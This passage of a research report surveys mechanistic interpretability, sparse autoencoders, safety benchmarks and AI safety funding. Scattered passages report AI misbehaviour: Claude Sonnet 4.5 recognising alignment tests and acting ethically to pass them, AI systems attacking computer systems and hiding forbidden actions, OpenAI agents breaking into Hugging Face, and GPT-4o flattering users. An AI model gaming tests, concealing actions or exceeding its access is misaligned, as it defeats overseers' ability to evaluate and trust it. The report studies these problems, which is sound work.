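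In 2021 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, pointed out that people were still discovering harmful behaviour in large models years after training them. They hoped that understanding the models' computations would let people anticipate problems in models not yet built (quoted in testingthewaters, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, 2026). Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* adds that engineers know exactly what arithmetic a network performs but not why that arithmetic produces the behaviour they see, which makes it hard to certify a model as safe.

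### From image networks to language models

The research that grew out of this worry began with image-recognition networks. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues at Google published a way to picture what a neuron, one unit of a network, responds to. A program starts with random pixels and keeps changing them until the neuron's output is as high as possible. From March 2020 to April 2021, Olah's group at OpenAI published a series of articles on circuits, which are small sets of connected neurons. Most of the circuits were in Inception v1, also called GoogLeNet, which won the 2014 ImageNet contest. For example, the group examined the weights leading into a car-detecting neuron and found that it responded to windows above wheels.

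*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) reports that Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps. Tests such as scrambling a network's weights had cast doubt on those maps. Olah wanted to know how the weights turned pixels into an answer, rather than which pixels mattered.

Several members of the group moved to Anthropic and applied the approach to transformers. Elhage and colleagues compared the work to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. One of the group's best-known findings was a pair of attention components called an induction head, which continues repeated patterns. Given "A B A B A", the first component labels each symbol with the one before it. The second finds a symbol labelled "A", which is a B, and predicts B.

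But many neurons made no sense individually. One in Inception v1 responded both to the faces of cats and to the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons. Two neurons can hold three concepts:

$$A = (1,\ 0), \qquad B = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \qquad C = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

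A later unit checks for A by multiplying the two neurons' values by A's two numbers and adding the results. The sum is 1 if only A is present and −0.5 if only B or only C is, and the next step can set negative values to zero. The scheme works well as long as concepts rarely occur together. If A and B are both present, the sum for each is only about 0.5. Someone who studied only the first neuron would find that it responds to all three concepts, and might conclude that it was meaningless.

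*A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* describes two ways researchers responded to superposition. Some designed networks that would have less of it. According to *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, one Anthropic design raised the share of neurons that a person could quickly and clearly interpret from 35% to 60%, but it may have made the remaining concepts harder to find. Weight-sparse transformers are a later attempt to reduce superposition by design. Other researchers kept ordinary networks and tried to separate the concepts after training, and this became the main line of work.

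### How a sparse autoencoder works

The usual tool for separating concepts is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first one's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned set. Anthropic (2023) brought the method wide attention with *Towards Monosemanticity*, a study of a very small language model. Training goes like this:

1. Run the language model on a large amount of text. For each token, record the activity at one point in the model as a list of numbers, $x$.
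2. Multiply $x$ by a grid of weights and set any negative results to zero. This gives the feature activations $f$, usually a much longer list than $x$.
3. Give each feature a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as $x$. Multiply each direction by its feature's activation and add them all up to get a reconstruction, $\hat{x}$.
4. Adjust all the autoencoder's weights to reduce the loss, and repeat with more text. The language model itself never changes.

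In symbols,

$$f = \max(0,\; W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

$$\text{Loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The loss combines the reconstruction error with a sparsity penalty like the lasso's, but applied to the activations instead of the weights. The program keeps every direction at length 1, because otherwise it could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions long.

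Suppose $x$ is (3, 4) and $\lambda$ is 0.1. Features pointing along (1, 0) and (0, 1) can reconstruct it with activations of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 0.7. A single feature pointing along (0.6, 0.8) can reconstruct it with an activation of 5, for a penalty of 0.5. If this combination is common in the data, the autoencoder can lower its total penalty by learning a feature for it. The penalty also reduces activations slightly (here the best value is 4.95, not 5). Some later versions avoid this by penalizing the number of active features instead of the sum of their activations.

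To interpret a feature, researchers collect the passages where it is most active and write a label describing what those passages have in common. A language model usually does this now. To check the label, researchers give it to a language model with new passages, ask the model to predict how active the feature will be on each, and compare the predictions with the real values.

Averaging these scores over all the features can mislead. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe an extreme case in which most features detect particular pairs of words, but a small remainder that are always active and impossible to label do nearly all the reconstruction. The average score would still be excellent, so the team recommends weighting each feature by how often it is active.

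The reconstruction also leaves things out. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing a model's activity at one layer with the best autoencoders' reconstruction made its predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, replied that it is hard to correctly convert worse predictions into an equivalent amount of training computation. Even so, an autoencoder that loses this much could easily leave out what an auditor is looking for.

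### What it shares with post-hoc explanation

A sparse autoencoder produces a post-hoc explanation, as defined at the start of this report, because it is applied to a model that has already been trained. It is also a surrogate, but it approximates the model's internal activity instead of its answers. Rudin's objection to surrogates therefore applies, because the autoencoder reproduces that activity imperfectly and the label on a feature is a further approximation.

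Under Saphra and Wiegreffe's narrowest definition, research is mechanistic only if it finds causal mechanisms in the steps between a network's input and output. Showing that a unit tends to be active when the text is about France does not qualify, because the model might not use that unit for anything.

Researchers can test causal claims by intervening on a network's internal activity, which they can't do with a saliency map. In activation patching, they run a model on "The Colosseum is in" and "The Eiffel Tower is in", copy the activity at one point from the second run into the first, and see whether the answer changes from Rome to Paris. They can also turn a feature up or down. In 2024 Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models and fixed it at ten times its usual maximum, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge.

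Interventions can mislead too. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths when added to its activity. He also found pairs of vectors that steered towards two different tasks separately but towards an unrelated third task together. So a model's behaviour when a feature is at ten times its usual strength may be poor evidence of what the feature normally does. Interventions that keep activity within its normal range, such as patching, are less likely to mislead.

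Many researchers dropped the strict definition of "mechanistic". Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that recent work rarely mentions causality and often uses the word for any inspection of a model's internals. Some of it uses gradient-based attribution, a family of methods that the term was meant to exclude.

### Two communities

Other researchers had been studying the insides of language networks since about 2016, with a popular workshop from 2018 and a track at their field's main conference from 2020. They had linked individual neurons to sentiment and grammar, studied attention, and built probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property such as part of speech from a network's activity. They had also learned to distrust some of their results. In several early studies, probes appeared to extract more information from random networks than from trained ones.

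The mechanistic researchers came to language models from work on image networks or from outside machine learning. Many joined because they thought advanced AI might threaten human existence and that understanding it could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly published on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, and some argued against publishing at all, in case their findings helped make AI more capable. Saphra and Wiegreffe think many researchers in the older community did not know the newer one existed. When the newer community began submitting papers to conferences, the older one complained that the newcomers were reinventing known methods.

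The boundary between mechanistic and older interpretability work was never really technical. In his popular guide, Nanda counted activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe are hardly neutral, since some of the older work is Saphra's own, but they credit the newcomers for the field's growth. Many researchers in the older group now call their work mechanistic too.

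The split hurt the newer work by separating it from the older researchers' debates about baselines, the simple methods a new one should have to beat, and about whether finding information in a network shows that the network uses it. Much of the early excitement about sparse autoencoders came before anyone had compared them with simple alternatives on a practical task.

### The test at Google DeepMind

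In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's team said its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to study how they work. By March 2025, Smith and colleagues had tested whether the results were useful on a task that matters for safety, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, an open Google model with nine billion parameters.

They compared a linear probe, which is a linear model that uses every number in a layer's activity, with a detector that used only one or a few of an autoencoder's features. If these features matched the concepts the model itself used, the team expected the second detector to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less opportunity to fit accidental patterns in the training data.

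The training set had 4,046 examples. The hardest test had 3,850, which came from different sources and used different jailbreaks (wordings meant to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). The team also made harmful-looking prompts harmless, for instance by asking the model to repeat the text in capital letters.

The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training examples and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. Detectors that used a single feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that used about 20 features fitted them well but did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than one trained on the real activity, so the autoencoder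 had discarded relevant information.

This was a small test of the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. A person can read a detector with 20 labelled features, which is a sparse linear model, but the probe has thousands of unlabelled inputs. The readable model was less accurate, probably because its features were less suited to its task than the columns of a loan table are to theirs.

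Readable features did help in another way. One of the best features for separating harmful prompts from harmless ones turned out to respond to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team corrected the data, which also benefited the competing probe. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) that simpler methods could uncover such flaws about as well. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how autoencoders repeatedly looked promising until the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. The two studies share authors, so they are not fully independent.

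Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected that the DeepMind test was not really about autoencoders. Even a perfect list of the model's concepts might not give better detectors, because what people label "harmful" may not depend on only a few of them. Another reader in the same discussion added that a probe trained on human labels finds the human concept, whereas an autoencoder is meant to find the model's own, which may be slightly different. This seems right, and it limits what the result shows about whether the features are real, but it matters less for whether they are useful. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that several failures together had changed the team's mind, and that it should not be so hard to find a use for a really good tool.

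Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable where nobody has the labels to train a probe. His group worked with a model that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. The group reduced this reliance by deleting the features that looked gender-related, without any data that separated gender from profession. This is the same kind of repair as deleting the asthma term from an additive model. Simply removing gendered words later turned out to work well too, and Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought.

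### Amodei's essay and the change of direction

A month after the DeepMind study, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published the essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He wanted something like a brain scan for AI that could reveal tendencies to deceive or seek power before a company released a model. He thought this might take five to ten years, but feared that extremely powerful systems could arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore asked AI companies to put more people on the problem, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in its models by 2027.

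The essay and the study are compatible, because Amodei was arguing mainly that people need to see inside models and DeepMind had shown that one way of doing so was disappointing, but they suggest different priorities for researchers. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering and would work directly on problems that stand in the way of AI going well, measuring its progress by experiment. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described research on models that behave differently when they recognise a test. Attempts at near-complete understanding had contributed nothing to this research, but it had worked to subtract a model's activity on one prompt from its activity on another and use the difference.

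The more ambitious approach had some successes in the same period. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers used a relative of the sparse autoencoder to trace how a Claude model wrote a rhyming couplet. Before the model started the second line, features for possible rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". This is good evidence that the feature influenced the choice of rhyme, because the researchers changed it directly and saw the expected effect.

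In another Anthropic exercise that month, four teams tried to find an objective that colleagues had trained into a model. Three succeeded, some with the help of autoencoders. But Marks, who worked on the exercise, notes that searching the training data by meaning also worked, so the exercise does not show that looking inside the model was necessary.

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's team announced a change similar to DeepMind's. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to aim mainly to break models down completely into understandable parts, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that the written reasoning of newer models reveals less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning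 is also less informative than that of earlier models. A second reason is that AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time.

By the end of 2026 both teams were judging their work largely by its uses, although Amodei's reason for urgency had become stronger. Neither had given up on autoencoders. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presented a new version of them in June, and DeepMind had said it would keep them as one tool among several. Researchers still disagree about whether autoencoders are good for steering a model. One paper found that they can't beat simple baselines, and a reply argues that they can. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page about a rap song on the subject, links to the reply.

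### Were the neurons readable all along?

Researchers developed sparse autoencoders because they believed individual neurons were mostly uninterpretable. Several groups challenged that belief in 2026. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., January 2026) found that neurons could describe a language model's computations about as sparsely as an autoencoder's features.

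The boldest challenge came in October, in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view as a member of Olah's group. He returns to the example that introduced superposition. In Inception v1, a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and the group supposed that later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

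Cammarata attributes most of the confusion to bad tools, flaws in the old network's design, and the way neurons grow during training. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". These uses look unrelated without the steps between them. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he counts positive and negative activity separately and estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job. He cannot yet explain 2–4%. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the figures depend on what counts as one job.

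*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's more technical companion study, reports better tests. For each token, the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They then had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Using only the description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text rarely mentions a subject as specific as Colorado. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired this way.

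In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model responds to a question about a password-cracking program and to another about the Bible. It adds "John" both times, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, so its two roles are related, though this isn't apparent from what activates it. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is a narrower claim than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still have unrelated roles on different occasions.

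Critics doubt that understanding individual neurons is enough to understand a whole model. Someone could label every neuron correctly and still not know how a million of them together produce a lie. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated Goodfire's switching-off test on 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number it needed rose about twentyfold. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review report, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

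If the neuron results hold up, they weaken the main reason for using an autoencoder on neurons. A neuron is part of the network's calculation, so reading it involves no reconstruction error, and only the label can be wrong. But many autoencoders work on the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the stream, because it has to carry far more information in limited space, but not in the neurons, because computing with overlapping concepts would create too much noise. If so, autoencoders would still be useful for the stream. Results that researchers have confirmed by intervening in the network, such as the planned rhyme, do not depend on which view is right.

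Neurons also have to pass the kind of test that autoencoders failed. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons did better at steering, roughly matching trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, so a model could still contain the knowledge even if it failed a test on the subject.

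## What sets the agenda in AI safety research

Safety research now has many benchmarks of its own. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a paper by researchers at the European Commission, cites a survey in which about 46% of the safety benchmarks dated from 2023 and another 15 came out in the first two months of 2024. The EU's AI Act also gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models pose systemic risks. Koch and Peterson think accuracy scores steered machine learning towards deep networks. If safety scores steer safety research in the same way, what they measure matters a great deal.

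### Safety scores and general capability

A company could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise, and report the rise as progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how many safety benchmarks would allow this:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics problems and medical exam questions, and put all the tests on the same scale.
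2. They combined the 12 scores into one capability score, weighting the tests to capture as much as possible of the variation among the models. It captured 70.8%.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

With $m$ models and no ties, the agreement is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2 - 1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The squared differences add up to 4, so $\rho$ is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80%. The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure is probably measuring much the same thing. Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low.

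In the table, a higher score always means a safer model. A negative correlation therefore means that more capable models did worse.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages correctly (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
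| MT-Bench | Gives answers that match human preferences | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists attempts to get harmful answers | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user prefers | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacks knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general capability. The scoring rule can be enough to cause this, as it is for calibration, or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A common measure, the Brier score, averages the squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome, and lower is better. A model that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, but their Brier scores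 are 0.09 and 0.24. Across the chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with only 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone.

The sample of 26 models is small, so a measured correlation of 40% could easily reflect a true value anywhere from about 0 to 70%, and the results near the cut-off are uncertain. A high correlation also doesn't show that safety research achieved nothing, because newer models may have had both more computation and more safety training, in which case some of the correlation would come from methods that worked. The result for weapons knowledge is true almost by definition, because the benchmark counts correct answers as failures.

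Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing safety methods on the same model, which holds underlying capability roughly constant. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but point out that later researchers often ignore such norms. They want researchers to report every new safety benchmark's correlation with capability.

The models in that study are now old, but in a newer case capability raised a safety score in another way. Google DeepMind's interpretability team describes how Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with noticing a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

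Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks, so a public leaderboard can't explain why so many safety researchers took it up. Interpretability researchers did have scores to improve. The DeepMind team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, measuring how accurately they reconstructed a model's activity with a given number of active features. The team now thinks that it would have progressed much faster by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks, and that it learned little in the first six months about whether they would lead to an interpretable account of a model. This account comes from people explaining why they changed course, but they had little reason to exaggerate their own mistakes.

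Practical tasks can mislead too. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector would do very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lies more carefully. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to judging interpretability by a chosen score, since the original hope was that real understanding would be useful in ways nobody could specify beforehand.

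### What the funders asked for

Early in 2025, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, offered about $40 million over five months for work in 21 areas. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and it has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), it marked eight areas as favourites, including jailbreaks, models that pretend to be aligned, and practical uses of access to a model's internals. It said it would set a high bar for three others and advised applicants to choose something else if they could.

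Building interpretable models was one of those three, under the name "more transparent architectures". Coefficient Giving told applicants that the idea was promising in the abstract but had long had an appeal "out of proportion to its tractability", and that its staff might not be able to tell good proposals from bad ones. Applicants had to plan to eventually build a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has only 70 million parameters, and to check that it was easier to interpret than existing models. It did not have to match the best models. Coefficient Giving also warned that translating part of a network into sentences or logic is not progress by itself, because even a matrix multiplication can be put into words.

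Coefficient Giving gave no such warning about a related topic. It wanted small models that do very little reasoning internally and write most of it out in ordinary language. The written reasoning would be readable by design, but the network that produces each word would still be a black box.

One of the other five transparency topics was new ways of finding the features a model represents. For this topic, the funder wanted researchers to look beyond sparse autoencoders and said it would rather not fund small changes that improve an established score. It also wanted new interpretability benchmarks, partly because benchmarks had given capabilities research clear targets. The funder was trying to get the benefits of a common test without the narrowness that Koch and Peterson describe, and it is too early to know whether that will work.

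The Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began in July 2025 with just over £15 million. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 areas, from cryptography to cognitive science. One is interpretability, and the agenda's page on it covers detecting lies, making current methods work on future models, editing a model's internal state, and finding situations in which a model would behave maliciously. All of these start from a trained network, and none involves building a model that is interpretable by design.

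The awards covered a slightly broader range of work than the list. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, 101 full proposals and 60 awards, funded from a total that had grown to £27 million. One award went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in natural language so that people can inspect the reasoning. This is closer to the written reasoning that interests Coefficient Giving than to a rule list or a concept bottleneck. UK AISI had planned to take applications for another round in the summer, but according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*, it is now unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026.

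Open Philanthropy wrote that its choice of areas was biased towards those its grant evaluators knew. UK AISI said it deliberately chose areas that other safety researchers underrate, but that it described some in more detail because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them. Many of its questions about alignment, for instance, concern AI debate, in which models argue opposing sides to help a person judge an answer. In 2016, DARPA listed interpretable models among the strategies it wanted, but then chose test problems that suited deep networks. In both periods, the people writing the call knew more about networks than about the alternatives.

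These calls are good evidence of what funders wanted, but weaker evidence that the money changed what researchers did, because researchers can apply for funding for work they had already planned.

The sums have since grown. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the funder says it committed $168 million to technical safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. Its largest safety grant ever, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. How much of this reaches technical research depends on what one counts. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's 2024 funding for technical alignment and oversight projects at only about $12 million. (Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's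 main funder.)

Coefficient Giving has a lot of influence over AI safety research. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates that it donated about $400 million in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders listed. For 2026, the Bulletin expects it to give about $1 billion of a total of nearly $1.8 billion. These figures are often best guesses, some of the money is counted twice, and the list omits governments and what AI companies spend on their own research. Even so, someone who needs a large computing budget to build a more interpretable language model has few other places to ask if Coefficient Giving turns them down.

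### Who can study the strongest models

An outside researcher can usually send prompts to a leading company's model and read its answers, which is called black-box access. White-box access means examining the model's weights and internal activity, and grey-box access falls somewhere between the two. Outsiders may also need source code, training data or the results of the company's own tests. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes everything beyond black-box access as highly limited, and even black-box access as being at the developer's discretion.

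These limits on access affect which questions people can ask. Before Claude Sonnet 4.5 was released, the researchers working on it had to change its internal activity, which nobody outside Anthropic could have done without the company's permission. An outsider with only black-box access would have seen a model that passed every test. Access also affects public decisions, because companies increasingly cite outside evaluations to persuade governments that their models are safe enough to release. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access, with the fullest for cases such as a model far more capable than earlier ones or a release that depends on the evaluation.

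AI companies let some outsiders examine their systems, but they choose whom to admit and how much to disclose. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, helped conduct an independent investigation after OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Google DeepMind often mentions outside assessments of its models without naming who did them.

Open models are the main evidence against the idea that companies control the field through access. Anyone can download Qwen, Llama or Gemma and examine every weight, and much of the research on neurons and sparse autoencoders used these models. DeepMind's discouraging test of autoencoders used Gemma 2, so an outside group could have run it. Companies have the most control over the newest and most capable systems, which also worry safety researchers most. Control over access does little to explain why so few people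 build interpretable models, since that work requires computing power and data but not another group's weights.

Companies also contribute to outside funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also back it. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, leading developers and philanthropic partners set up a separate fund of more than $10 million in 2023, which has paid for several studies of dangerous capabilities. Studies like these are useful to the developers, but neither fund's announcements show that companies vetoed a topic.

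### Training and shared tools

Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin wrote that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. These figures are a rough impression, but nobody seems to dispute the growth. Many of the newcomers came through short programmes instead of ordinary doctorates. Nanda, for example, takes on trainees through MATS, a fellowship that pairs people new to safety research with established researchers.

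Safety funders pay for much of this training. Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* records a 2025 grant of £845,790 from Open Philanthropy to ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering to people who want technical jobs in alignment. Open Philanthropy, which also decides which research to fund, therefore helps decide who will be qualified to do it.

Trainees also need projects they can finish in a few months. Free software such as TransformerLens, which Nanda started, lets a student record and change the internal activity of an open model with a few lines of code. A shared set of tests called SAEBench makes it easy to compare a new autoencoder with older ones. A student who wants to try a new, more readable kind of language model must first train it, then find a way to show that it is more readable. SHAP had a similar advantage over interpretable models.

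The DeepMind team's own account is evidence that training affects the choice of topics. The team says it chooses problems partly by what its members are good at, and it counts working with a model's internals among their main skills. But researchers can change direction. The team stopped prioritizing sparse autoencoders after a year of work on them, and Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring. Even so, the team moved to other ways of studying trained networks rather than to building readable ones.

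There are no good figures on what trainees work on afterwards or whether they would have chosen differently with other mentors. This is the possible influence on the agenda with the least data behind it.

### Does interpretability get too much attention?

Some safety researchers think the field has put too much effort into understanding the internals of neural networks. In 2023 Stephen Casper argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that nearly every plan for making AI safe has a place for interpretability tools, yet engineers get little use from them. He asked why tools meant for high-stakes problems weren't already helping with real ones. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* went further and argued that preventing deception looked much more workable than detecting it by inspecting a network's internals.

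Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott make a sweeping case against mechanistic interpretability in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). They argue that large networks are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracking molecules. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might be a paragraph long. If a paragraph were enough to capture how the model works, they argue, the model could have been far smaller. A summary also has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

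This is close to Rudin's argument against post-hoc explanations, and it has the same weakness. It does not rule out a short, accurate answer to a narrow question, such as whether the model has detected that it is being tested.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's other argument is that mechanistic interpretability has a poor record. DeepMind researchers spent months studying how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, does one task, and found a group of components that seemed responsible for it. When the format of the task changed slightly, those components did worse, so they were at best part of the explanation. Hendrycks and Hiscott also count saliency maps among the failures, which is a little unfair, since mechanistic interpretability began as an alternative to them.

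They conclude that the field should get attention based on its results, not "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". They offer no figures for this claim about motives, and the funding calls support it only in part. Open Philanthropy devoted a third of its 21 areas to transparency, but its favourite among them required a comparison with the best methods that don't look inside the model. Open Philanthropy also shared the critics' doubts about autoencoders. Interpretability was one of UK AISI's 11 areas. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the share of safety money or staff that goes to interpretability, which is what both sides are arguing about. Hendrycks also has a stake in the answer because he helped develop representation engineering, the alternative that the article recommends, which looks for patterns across many neurons instead of tracing individual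 circuits.

Stanford researcher Chris Potts replied to views like these in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), a paper for a meeting of interpretability researchers. He points out that people built neural networks and can inspect every part of them, while biologists have neither advantage with cells and have not given up. He also lists cases where looking inside a network helped researchers build better models. In 2013, for instance, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus used a method for visualising a network's features to improve an ImageNet classifier.

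On safety, Potts concedes most of the critics' point. When an update made GPT-4o flatter users excessively, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the model's training and instructions. As far as the public knows, analysing the model's circuits played no part. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend heavily on testing its behaviour and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when those tests stopped working.

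The tests did begin to fail with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month after he wrote, and examining the model's internals helped. This is the best evidence so far for the defenders. But Anthropic's researchers got their result by comparing the model's activity on two contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. This method is closer to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend than to tracing circuits, so the case supports working with a model's internals more than trying to understand them completely.

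Nanda makes a more modest case for interpretability in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argues that no available method will be highly reliable, but that interpretability is worth having because it may fail in different cases from other methods. Suppose that behavioural tests miss 10 of every 100 dangerous models, and that an internal check misses half of all dangerous models. About five get past both if the two fail independently, but all ten do if the internal check misses those same models. The value of a mediocre method therefore depends on whether it fails in the same cases as other methods. Nobody has good data on that for deceptive models, since researchers have mostly had to create their own examples.

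Other reasons to study networks have little to do with deception. Amodei mentions decisions that the law requires to be explainable, and scientific models that predict protein structures without giving biologists any insight into them. Potts would like the field to justify itself less by AI safety, which would also make it less dependent on a few safety funders.

### Where the comparison with earlier machine learning is weak

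In the years after AlexNet, a research group could see from a leaderboard that it should switch to deep networks. Safety funders have had no such leaderboard, and their published reasons are arguments about what might go wrong. Open Philanthropy argued that AI systems about as capable as people might develop goals that conflict with their developers' goals, and that the methods that keep such systems safe might stop working on systems much more capable than people. Scores on present-day models cannot settle either forecast.

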